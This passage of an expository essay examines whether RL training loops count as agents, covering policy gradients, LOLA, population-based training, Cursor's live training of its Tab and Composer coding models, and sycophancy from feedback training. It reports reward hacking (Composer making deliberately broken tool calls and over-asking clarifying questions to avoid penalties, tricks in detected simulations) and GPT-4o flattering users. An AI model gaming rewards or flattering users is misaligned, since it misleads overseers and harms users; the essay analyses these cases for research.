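In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020) derive a gradient with three terms, each multiplied by the return after the updates. One term is for the actions before the updates, one for the learner's own later policies, and one for the other learners' later policies. They also show what can go wrong if a method accounts for the learner's own updates but not the other learners'. In their example, one player picks a number x and the other picks y, and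 the first receives xy while the second loses xy. Each player takes one gradient step before the game is scored.

Suppose y starts at 1 and the step size is 0.5. The first player's score after both steps is (x + 0.5)(1 − 0.5x), which is 0.5 at x = 0. A method that ignores the other player's response keeps raising x until it reaches 2, where the score is 0. A method that accounts for the response stops at x = 0.75, where the score is 0.78. The first method has the same problem as the farmer with wheat, even though it looks one step further ahead than an ordinary policy gradient.

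LOLA does steer its environment, but only as well as it models the environment's response. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA models the other learner as following its plain gradient, which is false when both learners use LOLA. Each then models the other as a learner it can shape without having to adapt in return, and LOLA's extra term can push both away from a stable solution they had already reached.

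### The people who choose the learner

In practice, people carry out most outer loops by hand. A team trains several versions, compares them, keeps one, adjusts its settings and starts again. This is close to what PBT does, but slower and with human judgement instead of a fixed score.

The second process matters because the inner loops that companies use tend to be short-sighted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reports that most deployed recommenders optimise engagement only for the short term, and that training from human feedback generally optimises only the reward for the next response. The people comparing the results may consider much longer-term effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe that choosing which recommender to deploy implicitly means choosing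 which internal states to induce in its users. They propose estimating those effects from past data before deployment.

What selectors choose depends on how far ahead they look. Suppose two farms have the slowly changing soil described earlier. One keeps a quarter of its land in clover, the other has just switched to all wheat, and neither farmer is learning. An owner who compares their total income over eleven rounds or fewer will keep the wheat farmer, but over twelve or more the clover farmer earns more. An owner who compares income over the longer period can therefore end up improving the soil without knowing anything about it.

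Human selection is also much weaker per step. In the news simulation, PBT made a hundred rounds of comparisons every thousand steps, whereas a team might compare a handful of versions in three months. But people can consider why a version did better and foresee a lasting effect that no run has yet produced.

Whether the pursuit of later reward belongs to the training loop or to the people depends on what happens when one part changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing PBT makes the cooperation decay. Keeping PBT but removing the effect of one step on the next makes defection the best policy for both loops. The cooperation therefore depends on PBT, the learners and the environment together. If PBT runs automatically on the same reward, it makes sense to count it as part of a larger training loop, although the inner learner by itself is still short-sighted.

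Developers are different because reward is usually a means for them, so their selection steers toward reward only as far as it serves their goals. Researchers who design these algorithms do optimise for reward, but they also want methods that need little data and computing and that work on many tasks. If a recommender raised its accuracy by driving off half the readers, PBT would copy it, but the developers, if they noticed, would probably change the score or drop the recommender.

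But developers have to notice that they are selecting for effects on users. PBT sped up training on the news site, so a developer could add it for that reason alone and also get a larger change in readers' interests. A company that keeps whichever recommender has the highest revenue after three months is also selecting for lasting effects on its users, even if nobody there has asked how that recommender affected them.

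## On-policy training on live users: Cursor's coding models

Most of the experiments so far took place in bandits, gridworlds, games and simulated websites, which a researcher can restart at will. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains two of its models on people at work, and it can't reset those people or their code. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of the file that the next suggestion has to fit, and it may still be there years later. (SpaceX now owns the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August.)

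### Learning when to suggest nothing

Tab, the smaller of the two models, predicts what a programmer will do next. It runs every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and in September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its prediction, and the programmer can accept it with the Tab key or ignore it.

Cursor wanted to show fewer useless suggestions. One option was to leave Tab alone and train a separate filter to hide the suggestions that people would probably reject. Jackson and colleagues chose to change Tab itself with a policy gradient, and they explain the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

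0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing it therefore beats showing nothing exactly when p is above 25%. (Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

If Tab shows a suggestion in a given situation with probability s, and programmers accept it with probability p, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the logit for showing it is s(1 − s)(p − 0.25). At s = 0.5, the slope is 0.0375 if programmers accept 40% of such suggestions, and −0.0375 if they accept 10%. This calculation doesn't require Tab to estimate p. Jackson and colleagues presume that the network comes to represent the chance of acceptance, or at least whether it exceeds 25%, but a large collection of learned patterns for when to withhold suggestions could earn the same reward.

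A policy that rarely shows suggestions also learns slowly, as in the moved-cheese example. When Tab shows nothing, its reward is 0 whether or not the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. Suppose s has fallen to 0.01 in some situation, and programmers' tastes then change so that they would accept 60% of suggestions there. The slope is then 0.0035, about 25 times smaller than at s = 0.5.

Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new *checkpoint* (a saved version of the model) and collect the data for the next update. At the average rate of traffic, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time.

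The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions per request as before. If the old rate was 30%, for example, 100 suggestions from the old model would bring 30 acceptances and 70 rejections, while the new model would bring about 30 acceptances and 49 rejections for the same requests. The simplified reward would rise from 5 to 10.6, almost entirely because of fewer rejections.

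Programmers probably do find that less distracting. But an accept rate is easy to raise in unhelpful ways. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on it could favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub began to optimise its own coding assistant for, among other things, the number of characters that people accept and then keep.

### A coding agent on a five-hour cycle

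Composer, the larger model, is an agent that reads and edits files and runs terminal commands, often taking many steps before the programmer sees a result. Cursor does most of its reinforcement learning in simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes environments that copy real Cursor sessions as closely as possible, in which the model makes several attempts at each task.

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a further training stage that uses live sessions, on the grounds that a simulation can copy a programmer's computer much more faithfully than it can copy the programmer. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new checkpoint for serious regressions. If the results are good,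 Cursor releases the checkpoint to users. This can happen as often as every five hours. The tests are a small outer loop, since a checkpoint can fail them even if it would have earned more reward from users.

Cursor's Federico Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, an infrastructure company, discuss the drawbacks of live training in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Dzhulgakov says that in simulation a model can try the same prompt 16 or 128 times, and the learner can compare the results. With a live user, the model gets only one attempt, so the group comparison in GRPO isn't available. Cassano adds that live training can't build a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback. Similarly, a bandit policy that almost never pulls the good arm gets almost no feedback about that arm.

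In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions over the same period, the trained version of Composer 1.5 made edits that stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give starting rates or margins of error, and an edit can persist simply because nobody read it carefully. Still, fewer complaints and more surviving edits together are reasonable evidence that the training helped.

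### Two loopholes

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer "figured out" that it would never receive a negative reward if it deliberately made a broken call on a task it was likely to fail.

A policy gradient can produce this pattern without the model figuring anything out. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer breaks 2% of its calls by accident. Cursor discards the broken calls, so training never reinforces them. On a hard task, valid calls succeed 20% of the time and earn −0.6 on average, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls then become more likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. With α = 2, they would go from 2% to half of all calls in about fifty average updates. On an easy task, valid calls succeed 90% of the time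 and earn 0.8 on average, so training makes broken calls rarer.

In this example, a programmer with a hard task gets a failed call instead of a one-in-five chance of a working result. Cursor doesn't report how often this happened. It fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a valid call on the hard task scores 0.4 higher on average, so training makes broken calls less frequent again.

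Discarding samples can cause similar trouble in simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites a group that ignored attempts that ran past the length limit and then saw its model's outputs grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from ignoring such attempts at small scale and kept them in.

The other loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its reward, while asking a question instead could not. Tab's reward similarly gives 0 for showing nothing, but Cursor intended that silence. When Composer's edits usually go badly on a type of request, each failed edit makes it less likely to edit and more likely to ask. Some of this shift is useful, because Composer should ask when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, and that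 editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened.

They don't explain the quirk. A reward with no penalty for asking questions could have this effect. Suppose a correct edit earns 1, an incorrect one earns −1, and the reward also covers the edit that follows the programmer's answer. If asking raises the chance of a correct edit from 95% to 96%, it adds 0.02 to the expected reward, so training favours asking even though the request was already clear. A penalty of 0.1 per question would prevent that, but would still favour asking when it raises the chance from 50% to 90%, which adds 0.8 before the penalty.

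Because of the loophole, programmers got more questions and less of the code they had asked for. Cursor staff noticed the trend by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, though they don't give the new formula.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer was "recognizing" that it wouldn't be punished for code it didn't write. That could be true, but the falling edit rate is no evidence for it, since ordinary policy-gradient updates predict the same fall. One test would be to freeze the policy and state in its prompt that invalid calls now count as failures. A policy that had worked out the scoring rule might stop breaking calls at once, while one with a trained habit would more likely carry on. Cursor reports no such test. (Exploiting a flaw in the reward is in any case different from aiming at reward.)

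Cassano also claims on the podcast that the model sometimes realises it is in a fake environment and tries tricks there. Again, a simpler explanation is possible. If training rewarded a trick only when certain details of the simulator were present, those details could come to trigger it.

### What the loop steered

The training loop clearly steered Composer's outputs. Composer edited less under one reward function, and staff restored its editing with another, as the definition of steering requires. The loop probably also steered what happened to programmers within a session, since they kept more edits from the trained version and had fewer reasons to complain. Composer gets feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, so if we treat that period as the episode, this is steering within an episode.

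Programmers' habits take longer to change. Suppose Composer's edits are usually right, and a programmer gradually stops reading them. More edits then persist, including bad ones, and the reward goes up. The training loop would have changed its own environment, but an update in April would give no credit to the good edits in March that made the programmer careless. It would only reinforce the edits that now get past a careless reviewer. The loop would therefore influence its environment without steering it, as the ordinary farmer does with the soil.

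Cursor does not report measuring such habits. Its A/B test wouldn't easily reveal them, because both groups had presumably used earlier checkpoints, and any habits they picked up from those would cancel out in the comparison.

The reward may come to cover more of this. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours, so that users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. With feedback arriving later, the return would include more of the consequences of the agent's actions. Shortening the training cycle from five hours to two would keep the data closer to the current policy, but it wouldn't make any reward cover later consequences.

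### Whether users change

Researchers first studied this with simulated people, such as the readers of the 2020 news site in the experiments on population-based training. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) simulated people with 100 copies of a language model, each with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and a language model following instructions may be much easier to sway than a person.

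Their mathematical model explains how a group could converge on a false belief. Each person treats the AI's view as independent evidence, although the AI learned it partly from that person, so everyone's evidence gets counted repeatedly. With N − 1 people, the group ends up wrong if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1, where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI. For 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be just above 0.1. The model has no reward, so it describes a loop that changes its users without steering them.

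Qiu and colleagues then analyzed about 838,000 real conversations from a site that gave people access to OpenAI's GPT models. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. After each of three switches to a new model version, the trend in variety turned downward. When they followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis found a shift in the same direction, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Over the year as a whole, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from newer human data, and any of those differences could change what people write.

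Meta has trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a user will put a heart on a message, which happens about once in a thousand messages. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The predictor had learned from past reactions and stayed fixed, so this loop was much less direct than Cursor's. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the new reward and by 28% with a larger one, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

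The more heavily trained version also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, sometimes when the conversation wasn't ending. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, because people often use a heart to end a conversation. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Composer had drifted toward asking too many questions and Meta's chatbot toward asking too few, and the reward explains the direction in each case. Meta's chatbot produced more of the messages that people already tended to heart, which could happen without any change in its users.

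Meta's staff did think further ahead than the reward. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. But Han and colleagues report no effect of the trained versions on whether people came back.

The best-known failure of training on user feedback is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests did not reveal the problem, because the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something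 was slightly off, but OpenAI still began the rollout on 24 April. It started reversing the update four days later.

This is good evidence that training on approval can make a model's outputs worse, and that people choosing between models by approval can miss the decline. It isn't evidence that the update changed users, because OpenAI doesn't report measuring their beliefs or habits before and after. The company says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, but it doesn't attribute that to training.

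In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to regret being flattered. It would also make the reward reflect lasting effects on users, who can be satisfied in the long term because the product is good or because they have come to depend on it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, borrowed value judgements or actions at odds with their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In about 50 instances, users seem to have come to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude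 had validated, and many appeared to act on them. In about 50 others, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and they often regretted it.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential also got more thumbs-ups than average, so training on thumbs-ups alone would tend to reinforce them. Their share of the conversations that users rated rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues are unsure why. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more. The study also didn't compare users of a model trained on ratings with users of one that wasn't, so it doesn't show whether such training changed anyone.

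Rising approval is also hard to interpret because models can adapt to people quickly. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a small language model learned online from a user's messages, and its win rate on the user's preferences rose from parity to over 85% within 50 interactions. When the experimenters reversed the preference after 250 interactions, the model adapted to the new one. If programmers accept more of Tab's suggestions next year, the accept rate won't show whether Tab has learned what they like or they have grown used to what it offers.

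Cursor could run an experiment to test whether training on programmers' feedback changes the programmers or their code. It could randomly assign programmers to a model that keeps training on their feedback or to a frozen copy, wait three months, and then give everyone the same frozen model. If the groups still accepted suggestions at different rates, the difference would have to lie in the programmers or in the code they had written. To distinguish steering from influence, Cursor would also need a third group whose model trained on a different reward, to see whether their habits changed in a different direction. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run randomised studies of this kind, though they suggest that outsiders could run similar ones with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

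## Whether the training loop counts as an agent

The farmer's ordinary training loop makes the same update whether clover would improve the soil or harm it, so it influences the soil without steering it. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

They contrast a firm with a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

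### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

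and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30.

Testing whether the mouse is an agent requires a *mechanism intervention*, which changes the rule behind an outcome (here p or q) in every episode, so that the mouse can learn about the change from experience. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into a habit, wouldn't be enough, because the mouse wouldn't know about the move and would still go right.

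| p | q | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse that chooses for the sake of the cheese should end up following the last column.

Further interventions separate the mouse's goal from its means. If q is 0.5, the mouse is equally likely to find cheese wherever it ends up. Its position matters only as a means to the cheese, so the mouse has no reason to respond to a change in p. If p is 0.5, the mouse's choice does not affect where it ends up, so it has no reason to respond to a change in q. A mouse that still switched sides then whenever the cheese moved might just be turning toward the smell.

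Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments like these identify every decision in a system and the goal that each decision serves. One is that agents always respond optimally. Training loops often don't, since a few unlucky early pulls can leave a loop stuck on the worse arm. A system that fails to adapt might therefore still be an agent, but an incompetent one.

A learning algorithm for bandits passes the test because its choices depend on the rewards of earlier pulls, so a lasting change in the arms' rewards changes which arm it later chooses. The same reasoning leads them to conclude that the training process is an agent and the frozen policy generally isn't, since most trained policies would behave differently only if retrained in a different environment.

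They also use adaptation to test whether a system is trying to influence a variable or only affects it incidentally, which is close to the difference between steering and influence. A training loop can pass this test for the cheese and fail it for the walls. Suppose some loops run in mazes whose resets repair the walls, and others run in mazes that nobody repairs. Their policies may well differ, because training reinforces walking through an accidental hole that stays open, but this is adaptation to a hole that already exists. A test for steering across updates would have to compare how often the mice gnaw, and the ordinary policy gradient makes gnawing less likely in both kinds of maze.

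It can be hard to tell which variables a system responds to. Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender whose reward is the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether it lacks this incentive depends on where the model came from. If developers fitted the model to past data on how people reacted to recommendations, a change in how recommendations shift opinions would change the model's predictions and therefore the recommendations. The recommender would then be adapting to how its users change, which counts as goal-directed influence on them.

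### When the arms swap

Some frozen policies adapt. Suppose the left arm of a bandit gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0. A developer trains a policy until it pulls left 99% of the time, and then the rewards swap.

If the policy is a *feedforward* network, its output depends only on its current input, which carries no useful information in this bandit, so the policy is just a fixed pair of probabilities when its weights are frozen. It keeps pulling left 99% of the time, and its average reward drops from 0.99 to 0.01 and stays there. If training resumes, REINFORCE takes more than fifty average updates to raise the probability of pulling right from 1% to 50%, as in the earlier two-armed bandit.

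A *recurrent* network carries an internal state from one pull to the next. If it also receives its last action and last reward as inputs, and its training included many swaps, it can learn a rule for when to change arms and keep following it with frozen parameters. When rewards are deterministic, one failure is enough reason to change. But if the good arm gives a reward 90% of the time, the bad arm gives one 10% of the time, and the arms swap about once in a thousand pulls, then after a long run of successes on the left, the chance that left is still good is 99.9%. One failure lowers it to 98.9%, a second to 91%, a third to 52% and a fourth to 11%. The best rule is therefore to change arms after four failures in a row.

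| System | After the swap | What adapts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen feedforward network | Keeps pulling left | Nothing |
| The same network with training resumed | Moves to the right arm over dozens of updates | The training loop, by changing the parameters |
| Frozen recurrent network trained on swaps | Moves to the right arm after a few failures | The policy, by changing its internal state |

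In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on a similar problem with an actor-critic method. Training lasted 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, and each episode had two new arms with randomly drawn chances of giving a reward. They then froze the parameters and ran 300 more episodes. The best five of 100 training set-ups lost less reward on average than UCB and Thompson sampling, another standard bandit algorithm, though more than the best possible method. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance, so the frozen network was using rewards to work out which arm to pull. They describe it as having learned a second reinforcement learning procedure, separate from the one that trained it.

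Such a network adapts only to changes that its training has prepared it for. Suppose it has learned to repeat an arm after a reward and to switch arms after a failure. Then the rule changes so that an arm gives a reward of 1 only if the network didn't pull it last time. Alternating would now get the reward on every pull, but the frozen network still repeats an arm after each success, so it gets the reward only on every second pull for as long as it runs. If training resumed, the updates could make it alternate. By the adaptation test, the frozen network is an agent with respect to swaps, while the training loop is a slower agent with respect to a wider range of changes.

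### When no single part pursues reward

A system can pursue reward even if none of its parts does. In an *actor-critic* method, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward they will bring. Kenton and colleagues model a one-step version in which the actor's only goal is to pick the action with the highest predicted reward, and the critic's is to predict accurately.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 for going right and 0.2 for going left, so the actor goes right. Then someone moves the cheese to the left. Going right now brings less reward than predicted, so the critic lowers its prediction and the actor starts going left. The mouse follows the cheese only because both the critic and the actor can change. With the critic's predictions fixed, the actor would keep going right, and with the actor fixed, the critic's predictions would improve without getting the mouse any more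 cheese.

A diagram of the system can hide this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had questioned a common way of analysing incentives because of an apparently reasonable diagram in which only the critic is an agent. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's predictions to the critic's goal, so this analysis would imply that the system isn't trying to influence either, which Kenton and colleagues say would be wrong.

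Their test instead finds two agents, the actor and the critic. The standard analysis doesn't apply to two agents, and they say researchers would need a new concept for what the two influence jointly. But a coarser diagram is also accurate. In it, one agent chooses an action, the action affects the state, and the state affects the reward. The incentive to influence the state and the reward reappears in this diagram.

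### When something else changes the action

Even a loop that follows the cheese may ignore other changes in how its actions work. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what happens when something alters an action after the policy has chosen it, such as when a supervisor overrides a robot or the robot damages its own motors.

Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms. Q-learning values an action by its reward plus the value of the *best* next action. Sarsa, an on-policy method, instead uses the value of the next action that the policy takes. Which action that is becomes ambiguous when something modifies actions, so they defined two versions. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that occurred, and Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the policy as if nothing would modify it. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those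 with the most total reward, without valuing individual actions.

One test was a small gridworld with a bottle of whisky on the way to a goal. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves often replace the ones the policy chooses.

| Algorithm | Which modifications it takes into account | Trained policy drinks the whisky? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | None | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | None | Yes |
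| Empirical Sarsa | Those to later actions | No |
| Evolution strategies | Those to current and later actions | No |

Suppose the whisky is worth 0.2, the goal is worth 1, and a drunk mouse reaches the goal half the time. Ignoring discounting, drinking is worth 0.7 and abstaining is worth 1. Q-learning wrongly values drinking at 1.2, because it calculates that value as if the mouse will make the best move from every later square. When the mouse stumbles, Q-learning gives the stumble a low value but doesn't lower the value of drinking.

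Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both converge to the policy that would be best if nothing modified the actions, provided that training keeps trying every action in every state. Since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy, this result contradicts Leike and colleagues' suggestion that the difference lay between on-policy and off-policy learning. REINFORCE wasn't in the comparison, but it should learn to avoid the whisky, because its return adds up the rewards that actually arrive and so is lower when a drunk mouse misses some.

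Q-learning would also avoid the whisky if the learner recorded the move the policy chose instead of the move that occurred. The stumbling would then be part of how the environment responds to a chosen move, which Q-learning takes into account. So the same algorithm can adapt to the whisky or ignore it, depending on which move the programmer logs.

Langlois and Everitt conclude that many reinforcement learning algorithms systematically fail to maximise reward when something modifies their actions. A Q-learning loop adapts if someone moves the goal, but not if someone starts overriding its actions. Whether it counts as an agent therefore depends on which change we consider.

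### Optimising systems and the intentional stance

Other accounts of agency use different criteria. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations toward a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. His first example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, it still reaches the same answer. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because nudging one ball changes where all of them come to rest.

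A bandit loop with plain softmax updates qualifies as an optimising system. If someone overwrites its parameters so that it pulls the good arm 10% of the time instead of 99%, the updates gradually bring the figure back up. Nothing restores the parameters of a frozen policy, but if someone moves the mouse to another square, a frozen table still leads it to the cheese. So the mouse, the table and the maze together also form an optimising system, although the table isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

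The farmer's loop is also an optimising system. It drifts back to all wheat after any disturbance that leaves some wheat in the ground, even though a field of all wheat earns less than one that is a quarter clover. Reliable convergence is therefore not evidence that a loop is pursuing reward.

Flint's notion of *retargetability* is more useful here. A system is retargetable if a tiny change would make it tend just as robustly toward a different target. A ball in a valley is not retargetable, because no tiny change will make it roll somewhere else. Changing the line of code that computes reward can redirect a training loop from cheese to water, but redirecting a frozen table requires rewriting its entries for many of the squares.

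Flint doesn't think every optimising system contains an optimiser. He argues that looking for one can be like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether the learner or the policy is pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues see a gap in his proposal because it doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ties agency to prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the *intentional stance*, in which one treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett considers the objection that this would make a lectern an agent, since one can correctly predict that it will stay put by supposing that it wants to. He answers that the supposition adds nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put.

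*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* quotes Sutton and Barto as saying that a reinforcement learning agent is always trying to increase its reward. They add that trying to maximise something doesn't mean succeeding. This is something like the intentional stance, and it often works for the mouse's training loop. Someone who knows nothing about the parameters or the step size can predict that if the cheese moves while the mouse is still exploring, the mouse will eventually head for the new corner.

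But the same person would also predict that the mouse will gnaw a lasting hole, because a rational cheese-seeker would. That prediction is wrong for the ordinary loop. To predict correctly, one has to reason from how the update works, which Dennett calls taking the *design stance*.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a definition by Orseau and colleagues that resembles the intentional stance. Under this definition, a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly by supposing that it has a goal. This doesn't help when the behaviour is a single choice between left and right, because the description of that choice is already as short as it can be. The definition also depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock in the pipe could qualify as an agent.

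### "The learner only changes parameters"

One objection to calling any of this agency is that a learner only changes numbers in a computer's memory and never touches the cheese or the walls.

This is a sound objection to treating the learner *by itself* as an agent. Suppose someone disconnects the table from the two-armed bandit and lets a coin choose the arms, while the learner keeps updating the table as if the table had chosen. The updates still push the table toward the good arm, although the table no longer controls anything. A system that picked the table's entries for the sake of reward would have no reason to do that. By Kenton and colleagues' criteria, the entries aren't the learner's decisions, because they still respond to the rewards after they stop affecting the rewards.

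The training loop passes the corresponding check. Its decisions are the pulls, so the way to cut off their effects is to leave the table connected and make both arms pay the same amount. The average update is then zero, whatever that amount is. (Individual runs can still drift by luck. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent never makes such unmotivated changes.)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the agent with the learning algorithm, then, more precisely, with an algorithm deployed on behalf of a human decision-maker. The qualification matters because a learner can't affect anything without a policy that acts.

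A complete record of parameter updates wouldn't by itself show that loops with quite different parameters and step sizes would all have brought the mouse to the cheese. The objection that a loop is only a policy plus arithmetic overlooks this. Dennett answers a similar objection by imagining Martians who can predict every particle in a stockbroker's body as he orders shares. If they saw only particles, they would miss that many other movements would have placed the same order.

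### "It has no model of the world and no foresight"

REINFORCE has no model of the maze and doesn't represent what will happen next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts learning in decision theory, where agents refine their beliefs about their environment, with learning in reinforcement learning, which is mainly computation. Anyone who thinks agents must have beliefs could conclude from this that the training loop is not an agent.

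The results on modified actions are evidence against requiring an agent to have a model of the world. Evolution strategies, which use only each policy's total reward, adapted the most fully, while Q-learning failed because it relied on an assumption about how its actions take effect. Some researchers also look to biology for forms of adaptation that involve no planning. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) draw on evolutionary dynamics and theories of the origin of life to develop an account of adaptive agents that goes beyond optimising reward.

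The training loop's lack of foresight limits what kind of agent it can be. As Kenton and colleagues note, one can tell a person about a change. The mouse's training loop has to encounter the new conditions before it can respond to them. If rewards improve elsewhere after the policy has stopped exploring, the loop may be no more of an agent than the frozen policy.

For the same reason, the loop can't prepare for anything beyond the end of a trajectory. Kenton and colleagues mention a much more demanding account by Richard Ngo, in which a goal-directed system has self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. REINFORCE contains no planning, so a loop that uses it wouldn't meet this standard unless the policy had learned to plan.

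### "A thermostat would pass too"

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by the adaptation test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues accept that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. The test may seem too easy to satisfy if including the design process is enough to make a thermostat part of an agent.

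A system that includes its designers is unsurprisingly an agent, because the designers are agents themselves. Comparing the systems without people is more useful. The thermostat then stops adapting, whereas an automatic training loop can still retrain the policy when the cheese moves to a new corner. Likewise, at Cursor, the updates alone made Composer edit less code, but staff had to change the reward.

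It is still an easy test, since a bandit algorithm that tracks two numbers can pass. Dennett treats the thermostat as the most degenerate case of a system with beliefs and desires, then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, some facts about geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, and better at detecting and adjusting to changes in its surroundings.

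If agency comes in degrees like this, a loop that trains a table for a small maze is near the bottom of the scale, and one that trains a coding agent on thousands of different tasks is some way above it. So a training loop still counts as an agent despite the objection, but that alone is no reason to expect it to plan ahead, resist being switched off or do anything else that people associate with more capable agents.

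### "It depends on where you draw the boundary"

Kenton and colleagues concede that their results depend on which variables the modeler includes. Their example is a model of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and the accuracy of the thermometer's readings. When the model includes all three, the blueprint counts as a decision and accuracy as its goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only accuracy makes the thermometer the goal.

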